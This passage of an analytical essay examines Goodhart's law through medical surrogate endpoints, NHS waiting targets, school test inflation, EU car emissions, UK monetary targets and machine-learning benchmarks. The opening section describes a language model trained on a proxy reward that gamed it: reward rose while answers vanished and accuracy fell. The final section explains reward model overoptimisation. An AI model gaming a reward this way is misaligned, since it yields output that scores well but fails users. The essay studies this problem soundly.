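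The rolling correlation stayed around zero and ended at −0.020. Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as decoupling, but they report no earlier period in which the correlation was high. Citations, jargon and length may never have been strongly related to correctness on these questions, so there may have been little link to break. The correlation is also hard to interpret once most responses contain no answer, because those responses all have a true reward of 0. The experiment used one model and one training run, so it is limited evidence about how well the method would work elsewhere.

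A simpler check, accuracy on 84 held-out questions, gave an earlier warning. Accuracy fell from 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps to 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45, while the proxy reward rose. This early fall also undermines another of the paper's diagnostics, the regret gap, which subtracts the rescaled gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward. The rescaling assumes that the two rewards move together during the first tenth of training, but accuracy was already falling during that period.

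The researchers also tried scoring how lawyerly a response looked, but this failed completely. The score depended mostly on length, which the training rewarded, so it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as the answers disappeared. An audit measure that shares features with the rewarded measure can fail along with it, just as coaching would raise scores on an audit test with familiar questions.

### Testing a proxy before using it

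Medical researchers have a strong reason to test proxies in advance, because patients may die if a proxy is wrong. They call a proxy for an outcome such as death or stroke a *surrogate endpoint*. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

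To check this, researchers look for a treatment that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and a surrogate that predicts the outcome. The most demanding condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. If blood pressure were a perfect surrogate for stroke, patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke whether they took the drug or a placebo. The drugs in CAST violated the condition, since they suppressed early heartbeats and yet increased deaths.

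The condition is difficult to establish. A trial with too few patients may fail to detect a remaining difference. The comparison can also mislead, because a patient who reaches a given blood pressure with a drug probably started with higher blood pressure than a patient who reached it without the drug. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another that acts differently.

Trial-level validation deals with some of these problems by comparing many randomised trials. Researchers estimate each treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, then calculate the trial-level R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that they can predict from the surrogate effects. Suppose three drugs reduce a marker by 10, 20 and 30 units. If they prevent 1, 2 and 3 deaths per 100 patients, the trial-level R² is 1. If they prevent 2, 0 and 2, it is 0, even if patients with lower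 markers live longer in every trial.

A school system could similarly introduce a bonus in randomly chosen districts and compare its effects on the rewarded test and on an audit test. This would show how the bonus affects the link between test scores and learning, but only for the methods teachers used to raise scores during the trial. Trials of existing drugs are likewise weak evidence about a new drug that lowers the same marker in a different way.

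## Do measures always fail once they become targets?

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence means that no measure stays good after becoming a target. English hospitals are a good place to look for a counterexample, because the government set them strict targets in the early 2000s while Scotland did not, and researchers have studied both the gaming and the results.

### Targets and terror

From 2001, the Department of Health published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals and ambulances. The ratings combined about 50 indicators but gave most weight to a few key targets, such as waiting times. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

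The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. At the end of the first year in which this target counted heavily towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

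Some of the improvement was fictitious. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a separate target for finding emergency patients a bed. Auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

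Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically. Patient surveys provide a rough check. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but their answers suggest that waits got shorter, though not as short as hospitals reported.

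### Did patients wait less for operations?

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares waits for non-emergency treatment in England and Scotland. The two countries had similar health policies until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. England then cut its maximum permitted wait in stages, from 18 months in 2001 to 9 months in 2004. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee for most of this time, with no comparable penalties for managers. The researchers subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out.

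On this estimate, the policy cut the share of people on the list who had waited over six months by about 20 per cent, the share who had waited over nine months by about 35 per cent, and the share who had waited over twelve months by about 60 per cent.

Gaming is unlikely to explain all of this. English hospitals could shorten a patient's official wait by temporarily suspending the patient from the list. But the researchers got similar estimates from hospital discharge records, which count every day from the decision to admit a patient until admission. Neither government used those records to judge hospitals, so they served as an audit measure. Their main gap is that they omit patients who left the list without being treated, about 15 per cent of those leaving it in England.

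Scotland's published figures were misleading too, even though its managers were under less pressure. The figures left out some patients, including those whom hospitals had classed as unavailable or low priority. In December 2002, the excluded patients made up 28 per cent of the people waiting. According to the published figures, almost nobody in Scotland waited over 12 months, but this no longer held when the researchers added the excluded patients back.

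England may also have increased its health spending faster than Scotland. Allowing for spending or staff numbers made most of the estimated effects smaller but did not remove them. The study can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties, because England introduced them together. The ambulance figures suggest that the penalties mattered, since the same target had existed for years without penalties.

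The multitask theory of Holmstrom and Milgrom predicts that hospitals will neglect whatever the targets leave out. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for this, again comparing England with Scotland:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the English policy |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
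| Wait at the 10th and 25th percentiles | About 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Additions to the waiting list | 8% higher |
| Emergency admissions | No detectable effect |
| Length of stay | No detectable effect |

So hospitals treated more people and did not simply keep them off the list. The researchers found no evidence that hospitals had moved less urgent patients ahead of urgent ones, and no fall in the quality of care, judged by death rates. Hospitals had manipulated the lists by suspending or removing patients, but this had not harmed patients' health on the measures the researchers examined.

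They also cite *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), a comparison of England with Wales that likewise found that the targets shortened waits. Bevan, who co-wrote it, had documented the gaming.

### The four-hour limit and deaths

Shorter waits are only part of what patients want from an emergency department. A doctor who rushes to beat the clock might miss something.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They found that waiting times improved dramatically, with no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. A smaller study of 15 departments, summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, found no change over the same years in deaths in the department or in return visits within a week. These results are reassuring, but the waiting-time target applied to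 the whole country, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without it.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how much the four-hour target shortened stays in emergency departments. They used records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when the target was for 95 per cent of patients to leave within four hours. The number of patients leaving spiked just before the four-hour mark. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to stays shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without the deadline. By this estimate, the deadline shortened stays in that range by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left within four hours only because of the deadline left 59 minutes sooner.

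Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because the deadline changes which patients leave just before four hours. Suppose that, of every 100 patients leaving in the hour before the deadline, 75 would have left then anyway and 25 would have stayed longer. If the smooth curve implies death rates of 2 per cent for the first group and 4 per cent for the second, we would expect 2.5 per cent of the whole group to die. If only 2.1 per cent die, the deadline has apparently prevented 4 deaths per 1,000 of these patients.

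Gruber and colleagues' real estimate was also about 4 per 1,000, a 14 per cent fall in deaths within 30 days. Deaths within a year fell by about 3 per cent. They calculate that, because of the target, about 17,800 more patients in 2012/13 survived at least 30 days.

The method assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried the healthiest, the deadline would seem to save lives when it did not. The hurried patients were about the same age as the others and had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimate too low. Simple falsification of times also seems unlikely to explain the results, since the researchers found signs of it in fewer than 1 per cent of records.

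Doctors distorted their decisions to meet the deadline. They admitted about an eighth more of the affected patients to a ward, but the extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital. These admissions, which Gruber and colleagues call placeholders, helped to raise total costs by about 5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Kelman and Friedman's finding of no side effects, though the two studies cover different years and use different methods.

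The evidence suggests that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions. Patients with more dangerous conditions had larger reductions in waiting time and in deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, yet the effect on deaths was about the same. Deaths fell for strokes and other conditions where speed matters, but not for cancer.

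The study estimates the effect of the deadline on hospitals that had already reorganised around it, not the effect of introducing it in 2004. It also measures time only from when a patient enters the department, so it would miss any harm to people waiting in ambulances outside. Even so, it is strong evidence that a heavily enforced target can improve what matters to patients.

### How a gamed target can still help

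In CAST, the drugs improved the measure in a way that killed patients. A hospital under pressure to meet the four-hour limit can do so in several ways, some of which help patients. Whether the target does good depends on how much hospitals use each one.

Suppose 100 patients a week used to spend five hours in a department. Under the target, the department gets 60 of them out an hour sooner by calling specialists earlier, and falsifies the records of the other 40 to show the same. To free the staff, it makes 20 people with minor injuries wait an extra half hour, which still leaves them well within the limit. The records show a saving of 100 hours. Patients actually save 60 hours and lose 10, a net saving of 50. The measure now shows twice the real improvement, but the target has still helped.

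If the department instead made 200 people with minor injuries wait the extra half hour, patients would gain 60 hours and lose 100. They would be worse off as a group, although the records would still show a saving of 100 hours. The link would then have reversed, rather than partly failed as in the first case. Evidence of gaming, even common gaming, isn't enough to establish which has happened, because that also depends on the size of the real gains. Bevan and Hood could therefore be right about the gaming, and Propper and colleagues about the waits.

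Targeting a measure can also make it less informative without harming anyone, or cause harm while the measure stays accurate. If an ambulance service changes a response time from nine minutes to eight in its records, the records become less informative, but the ambulance arrives no later. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The figures for new patients could have been accurate, so checking them would not have revealed the harm.

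The hospital studies therefore refute Strathern's sentence as a rule without exceptions, if a "good" measure is one that is still worth targeting. Several of these measures did fail, however, if "good" means that people can take them at face value. Campbell's wording fits the evidence better because it allows for corruption that grows with pressure without implying that the target does more harm than good. The case for the ambulance target remains weaker than the case for the others because none of these studies checked its reported gains against patient outcomes.

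### Old test questions and new ones

Machine learning researchers have tested the same idea by making new versions of old tests. For most of a decade, researchers competed to classify the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their programs might have become good at classifying those images without getting much better at recognising objects in general.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed largely the same, and each gain on the old images came with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. This suggests that years of competition had done more than fit programs to the old images, since otherwise the later programs would probably have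 lost most of their advantage on the new ones.

Much of the drop may have come from the new test. The researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the old images by checking how often people agreed with each label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that noise in those checks had made the new set harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of the chosen images had looked easy partly by luck, which is an example of regressional failure.

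Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking used data that nobody had been scored on before. The two sets of scores still usually agreed well, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

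Language models create a further problem because their training text may include the test questions and answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular set of school maths questions. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place. They found strong signs that many models had already seen questions from an older competition, and one model's advantage on the older questions was far larger than the other models'.

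Rankings can change when some models' scores are more inflated than others. Suppose three models score 80, 75 and 70 on an old test. If each scores 10 points lower on new questions, the old scores were too high but still put the models in the right order. If the second model had memorised many answers and falls by 15 points while the others fall by 2, the new scores are 78, 60 and 68, and the second model drops to last. Someone choosing between models needs the ranking to be right, while someone deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job needs an accurate score.

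Hospital waits really did get shorter, but the figures may have been unreliable for comparing providers, which is the opposite of the problem with ImageNet. A ranking of ambulance services by response time would have favoured those that rewrote their records. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its critical care for adults.

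## What happened when governments replaced a failing measure?

Governments often replace a measure when they find that people are gaming it or that it no longer tracks its goal. American job training, school tests, European car emissions and British monetary policy all have histories long enough to show what happened after the change.

### Job training in the United States

In 1982, Congress set up a programme to help disadvantaged people find work and earn more. Over 620 local training centres ran it and had much freedom to decide whom to admit and how to train them. The Department of Labor set each centre a standard, adjusted for things like local unemployment, and gave modest budget increases to centres that beat it. Courty and Marschke tried out their before-and-after correlation test on this programme. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how the programme's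 measures changed over 20 years.

Ideally, the department would have rewarded centres for how much the training raised trainees' later earnings. To estimate that, researchers have to admit some applicants at random, turn the others away and follow both groups. An experiment like this at 16 of the centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. That was far too slow for a yearly reward, so the department mainly counted how many trainees had jobs on the day they left the programme.

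But training had no natural end, so centres had some choice about when a trainee officially left. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept people enrolled for two or three years after last contact, apparently to keep failures out of the figures. The department therefore required centres to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

This limited the delay, but centres learned to use the full time allowed. On average, if a trainee had a job on the last day of training, they closed the case immediately. They closed other cases as soon as the trainee found work, or on the 90th day if the trainee found none. If centres had recorded employment when training ended, their employment rates would have been about 20 per cent lower.

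Training centres also chose which financial year to record their failures in. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64 per cent and has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs. It also has ten unemployed trainees whose 90 days are not yet up. Closing those ten cases now would cut its rate to 60 per cent and lose it the reward, so it waits until next year. A centre with 80 successes would still pass if it closed them now, and one with 50 has already failed, so both do better to close them now and start the new year without them. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records, and the centres that timed failures this way the most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke suggest that managing the dates took resources away from training, although weak centres may also have had more reason to game the measure.

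In 1990, the department changed the measures again, after investigations by Congress's auditors suggested that centres were placing people in jobs quickly without improving their skills. The new measures covered employment and earnings over the three months after a trainee left. The department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in a job, which was meant to reward efficiency but had added to the pressure for quick placements. A centre with a fixed budget of $1 million that placed 200 people spent $5,000 per placement, and could only get this down to $4,000 by placing 250.

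Courty and Marschke surveyed the staff of 13 centres about the change. Nine of the 11 centres that answered the relevant question said that case managers had begun to track people through the three months. One centre telephoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. After that, according to the managers, the centres did not contact these people again.

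Some of this probably helped trainees. Keeping a job for three months is worth more than having one for a day, and childcare may decide whether a trainee can keep one. But the sudden end of contact suggests that many centres aimed at the new date much as they had aimed at the old one. The survey was small, and most managers answered from memory.

The new measures still rewarded centres for preferring applicants who were already close to finding work. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started. Many of them still had the same job when they finished, and the centre could count them as successes.

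A 1998 law, which took effect in 2000, added a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the programme, so a trainee who stayed in the same job no longer looked like a success. It also extended the follow-up to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. But people often enrol just after their earnings fall. If someone earning $400 a week loses their job, enrols, and soon finds another job at the same pay, the new measure shows a gain of $400 a week even if the training was useless.

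| Measure | What it fixed | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Employment on leaving, with the 90-day rule | Centres could no longer keep failures on the books for years | They chose the best date within the 90 days |
| Employment and earnings over three months | A job on a single day was no longer enough | Some centres gave help that stopped when the three months ended |
| Earnings before and after, with a six-month follow-up | Centres got no credit for jobs that people already had | Earnings that would have recovered anyway counted as gains |

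Courty and Marschke see this as learning by trial and error, and argue that measures may need time to work. Their reading seems fair, since each change dealt with a real fault, but they could not rule out other reasons for the changes. Companies that sold classroom training, for example, had lobbied against the cost measure. The learning was also slow, with eight years between the first measures and the 1990 reform and another ten before the next. Better measures also do not prove that training improved, and the department would have needed another experiment like the one at the 16 centres to find out whether trainees gained more after 1990 than before.

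### A school district changes its test

School authorities replace tests fairly often, sometimes just because the old one has become dated. This gives researchers a chance to find out what the old scores meant.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied eight- and nine-year-olds in a large, poor American urban school district that they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and another from 1987, and published each school's results. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers no longer had a reason to prepare pupils for that test.

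The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was the national average for pupils of this age in spring, and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Score of the typical school | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, published scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, then returned to their 1986 level within three years. But on the old test, pupils scored four months lower than pupils had in 1986. The publisher had compared the new test with a more recent and stronger national sample. After the researchers allowed for this, pupils did about six months worse on the old test than on the new one.

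The most likely explanation is that schools prepared pupils for the old test until 1986 and then for the new one. After the same adjustment, the 1990 score on the old test is 3.7, the same as the 1987 score on the new one. Few teachers would have been preparing pupils for the new test in 1987 or the old one in 1990. The two scales don't match exactly, but this suggests that pupils knew about as much mathematics in 1990 as in 1987, and that most of the recovery was specific to the new test.

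Reading scores followed a different pattern, falling by eight months when the test changed and rising by only one month by 1990. Scores on the old test had also fallen since 1986, so the earlier results were probably inflated, but there was little sign that the inflation had returned. A new test can therefore stay informative for at least three years, although this one may have done so only because schools had not found an easy way to raise reading scores.

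Another possible explanation was that pupils hadn't tried on a test that didn't count, so the researchers gave one group a second version of the new test, with different questions and no consequences. Their scores were within a month of their official ones. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the new one but included other kinds of question, such as open-ended ones. After using pupils in two other districts to adjust for its difficulty, they found that pupils in the study district did seven months worse on it in mathematics and three months worse in reading.

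In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) argues that scores become inflated because lax security lets teachers cheat, not because of the stakes attached to a test. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987, a doctor called John Cannell found that every American state was reporting above-average scores in its elementary schools. Most of those tests had no formal consequences for pupils or teachers, and schools often kept the papers and ran the tests themselves.

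Phelps also objects to the 1991 study directly. It was a preliminary conference paper that doesn't explain what the stakes were, and nobody can repeat it without knowing the district or the tests. Two tests may cover different topics, and what teachers teach can change a good deal in four years.

These are reasonable complaints, and the missing details make the study weaker evidence than its fame suggests. But the study contains some evidence against Phelps's explanation. If teachers had leaked the questions or altered the answers, pupils should have done much worse on the second version of the test, but they did not. This check involved only about 135 pupils, and practice from taking the official version first could have hidden a small effect. The specially written test partly addresses the complaint about topics, because it matched the content of the district's own test.

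Phelps's statistics also give little support to the security explanation. On a rough measure of inflation, states with lax security scored 10.6 and states with tight security scored 8.9. In an analysis of 20 states that also controlled for general achievement, stakes and how often the questions changed, security had no statistically significant effect. Phelps calls this a poor test of the security explanation, because states may have described the security of a different test from the one with the inflated scores. The analysis was an equally indirect test of the effect of stakes, for much the same reason. Cheating and coaching can also occur together, and new questions would interrupt both for a while.

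By 2000, testing experts regarded the cycle as routine. *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable* (Hoff, 2000) reported that scores start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then slowly drop. Officials grow impatient and look for a new test, and the cycle starts again. In Washington state, the share of fourth-graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 21.4 to 37.3 per cent in two years. Maryland's pass rate rose from 31.7 per cent in 1993 to 44.1 per cent in 1998, then slipped slightly. Maryland had tried to design a test worth teaching to, with essays and scientific experiments, but the experts said the cycle was the same for every type of test. Texas, with six years of gains, and Massachusetts, with no significant gain in its second year, were exceptions.

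Part of the early rise in scores may be harmless, because the first scores were probably too low. Some of Maryland's tasks were so unfamiliar that teachers had trouble explaining them in the first year. Unfamiliarity also causes some of the drop in scores when a new test replaces an old one, which makes it hard to tell from the drop how inflated the old scores were. Koretz and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the old test again.

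### Car emissions in Europe

In 2009, the European Union adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits apply to emissions measured in a laboratory, but emissions on the road are what affect buyers, tax authorities and the climate.

The original test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was short and gentle, and the car stood still for about a quarter of it. A system that switches the engine off at a standstill therefore saved more fuel in the test than for most drivers. According to *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Between 2009 and 2020, official emissions fell by 26 per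 cent, but emissions on the road by only 12 per cent.

From 2017, the EU phased in a longer and faster test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It made the official figures much more realistic. Among German drivers who record their fuel use on a website, the gap between official and recorded fuel use for cars registered in 2018 was 30 per cent under the old test and about 8 per cent under the new one. By 2023, the gap under the new test had grown to about 12 per cent, though it seems to have levelled off in 2024.

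Since 2021, new cars have also carried meters that record all the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Díaz and colleagues analysed data from about 7.8 million of these cars. The gap is larger in the meter data than in the drivers' figures, probably in part because the meter data include more company cars, so the two sets of figures do not form one series.

| Cars | Official test | Source of road data | Gap |
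|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 30% |
| Registered in 2018 | New | Drivers' records | 8% |
| Registered in 2023 | New | Drivers' records | 12% |
| Registered in 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% |
| Registered in 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | New | On-board meters | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | New | On-board meters | 401% |

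The carmakers' association had earlier objected that drivers' records were "not fully representative", according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The records did turn out to differ from the official meter readings, but the meter readings were worse for carmakers.

The gap grew only slightly, from 18 to 19 per cent, and the 2023 figure is based on only 13 per cent of that year's cars. That figure would be about 23 per cent if the sample were not weighted to resemble all new cars. The evidence for the size of the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it grew.

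For plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or an engine, the official emissions figure depends on the *utility factor*, the share of driving that regulators assume is done mainly on the battery. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If regulators assume 80 per cent battery driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner does only 30 per cent of their driving on the battery, the car emits an average of 105 grams, which is 250 per cent more than the official figure.

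A longer electric range automatically raises the assumed share of driving done on the battery. If a bigger battery raises that share to 90 per cent, the official figure halves to 15 grams. If the owner now drives 35 per cent on the battery, real emissions fall only to 97.5 grams, and the gap grows to 550 per cent. Because the official figure is so small, the percentage gap can rise sharply even while real emissions fall slightly. The gap still matters because the official figure, not the real one, counts towards the manufacturer's limit.

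Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from all new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent, thanks to battery electric cars. Without those cars, the official fall was 16 per cent, and they put the fall on the road at 1 per cent. But their 2018 estimate relies mostly on drivers' records and their 2023 estimate on the meters, which show a gap between official and road emissions that is 5 to 7 percentage points larger. If the meters would have shown a similarly larger gap in 2018, the fall on the road without battery electric cars was probably nearer 6 per cent, still far less than the official figure.

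### Correcting the official figures

The meters allow regulators to keep the laboratory test but correct its results. EU law requires the European Commission to publish a method for doing this by 31 December 2026 and to assess whether it is feasible. According to the wording quoted by the European Environment Agency (EEA), the mechanism would use data from the road to adjust each manufacturer's average emissions, starting in 2030.

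Suppose a manufacturer's cars officially average 100 grams but emit 118 on the road, a gap of 18 per cent. Some years later, the official average is 90 but the cars emit 112, so official emissions have fallen by 10 per cent and real ones by about 5 per cent. A correction that held the gap at 18 per cent would count the new average as 95 instead of 90, because 95 plus 18 per cent is about 112. Díaz and colleagues describe a version that lowers the manufacturer's future targets to make up for the excess, and argue that it could start in 2027.

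A correction like this keeps the gap from growing but does not close it. For cars registered in 2021–2023, excluding plug-in hybrids, the average gap was 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat. If each manufacturer's own gap became its baseline, the manufacturers with the least realistic figures would keep their advantage.

The EU corrected the utility factor in 2025, but the ICCT's Peter Mock said that official figures would still be too low (newmobility.news, 2026). A further correction was due to take effect on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 assumptions until 2030 for plug-in hybrids that can travel at least 80 kilometres on the battery, then updating them regularly from real driving data (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The proposal still has to go through the EU's adoption process.

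The European Parliament's environment committee had backed a similar delay on 4 November, with stricter conditions. The cars would need a range of 120 kilometres and have to be made in Europe (Leroy, 2026, *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*). They would also have to cut their own power if the owner had not plugged them in for 750 kilometres. From 2030, officials would update the utility factor every year and could correct manufacturers' averages afterwards. The full Parliament planned to vote in December (Durán, 2026, *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*).

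By late 2026 the EU had good data on the gap but had not yet agreed to use them to judge manufacturers. The old test lasted for years partly because reliable road data were scarce. The plug-in hybrid figures persist even though regulators know they are wrong, and better measurement alone cannot fix that.

### From money to inflation in Britain

In the 1960s, British economists found a fairly steady relationship between the amount of money in the economy, people's incomes and interest rates. This suggested that the government could control inflation by controlling the growth of money. In 1971, the Bank of England freed banks to compete for deposits, and the relationship soon broke down. M3, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits, grew much faster than the old relationship predicted. At times, a firm could borrow from one bank and deposit the money with another at a higher interest rate,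 which raised M3 without anyone spending more. Goodhart based his 1975 remark on this experience.

Britain nevertheless adopted public targets for the money supply in 1976, and soon settled on a version of M3 that counted only sterling. The Bank of England had also been penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks avoided the penalties by helping firms to borrow directly from investors, in a form that M3 did not count. When the Bank ended the penalties in June 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books, and sterling M3 rose by about 5 per cent in one month.

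Margaret Thatcher's government had just made sterling M3 the centre of its economic strategy. It aimed for growth of 7 to 11 per cent in 1980–81, but sterling M3 grew by about 19 per cent. Policy was tighter than this growth suggested. The pound was strong, the economy was in a deep recession, and inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983. The government achieved its goal of lower inflation despite missing its target, but with a steep rise in unemployment. Raising interest rates until sterling M3 was back on target would probably have made the recession even worse.

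The government then tried other measures. In 1982 it set a single target range for sterling M3 and two other measures of money, one narrower and one broader. In 1984 it added M0, which is almost entirely notes and coins. M0 followed spending more closely because people hold cash mainly to spend it, but this also made it more a record of spending than a way to control it. The government suspended the sterling M3 target in 1985 and stopped setting one from 1987. For a time it guided policy by the pound's exchange rate with the German mark instead, and in 1990 it joined the European system that tied currencies together. By then inflation had returned to nearly 11 per cent. Currency traders forced Britain out of the system in September 1992.

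A few weeks later, the government set a target of 1 to 4 per cent for inflation itself. Changes in how people banked could no longer make the target misleading, because they altered the quantity of money but not shop prices. Officials could still use the money figures to help predict inflation, without having to meet a target for them.

The choice of price index still mattered. The usual index included mortgage interest, so raising interest rates to reduce inflation would at first have pushed the index up. The government therefore chose a version that excluded mortgage interest. In 1997 it gave the Bank control of interest rates, with an inflation target of 2.5 per cent, and required the governor to write a public letter if inflation moved more than one percentage point from the target. The first letter came only in 2007, after the government had switched to a different index and a target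 of 2 per cent.

The inflation target was by far the most successful of Britain's replacements, but it may not fully explain why inflation was low. Inflation was also low in countries without a target, including the United States, and the Bank of England's independence may have mattered as much as the choice of measure. The target was not designed to prevent banking crises, and stable inflation did not prevent the one in 2008. In October 2022, after the pandemic and a surge in energy prices, inflation reached 11.1 per cent.

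The Bank still needed a proxy under the new target. A change in interest rates takes up to about two years to have its full effect on prices, so the Bank has to act on a forecast instead of waiting for the inflation figures. That forecast can go wrong in the same way as the equations of the 1960s. But the public judges the Bank by actual inflation, so a bad forecast shows up within a few years.

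## What happens in machine learning when a reward or a benchmark is replaced?

Britain took 16 years to move from its first public target for the money supply to an inflation target. AI developers replace their measures much faster, sometimes within a year, and they can run the old and new ones side by side on the same model. Some of these measures are rewards, which training directly increases. Others are benchmarks, which developers use to compare finished models and usually optimise less directly.

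### How a reward model steers training

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time giving every option a probability and picking one. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, it predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher.

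The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the reward model may be scoring answers quite unlike any that people compared.

### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring the damage directly would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90 per cent of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

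The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. To describe this, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score R starts at 0, the fitted curves are:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
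- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α is how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β is how strongly the gains fade as d grows. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table gives examples for two invented values of β, with α set to 1.

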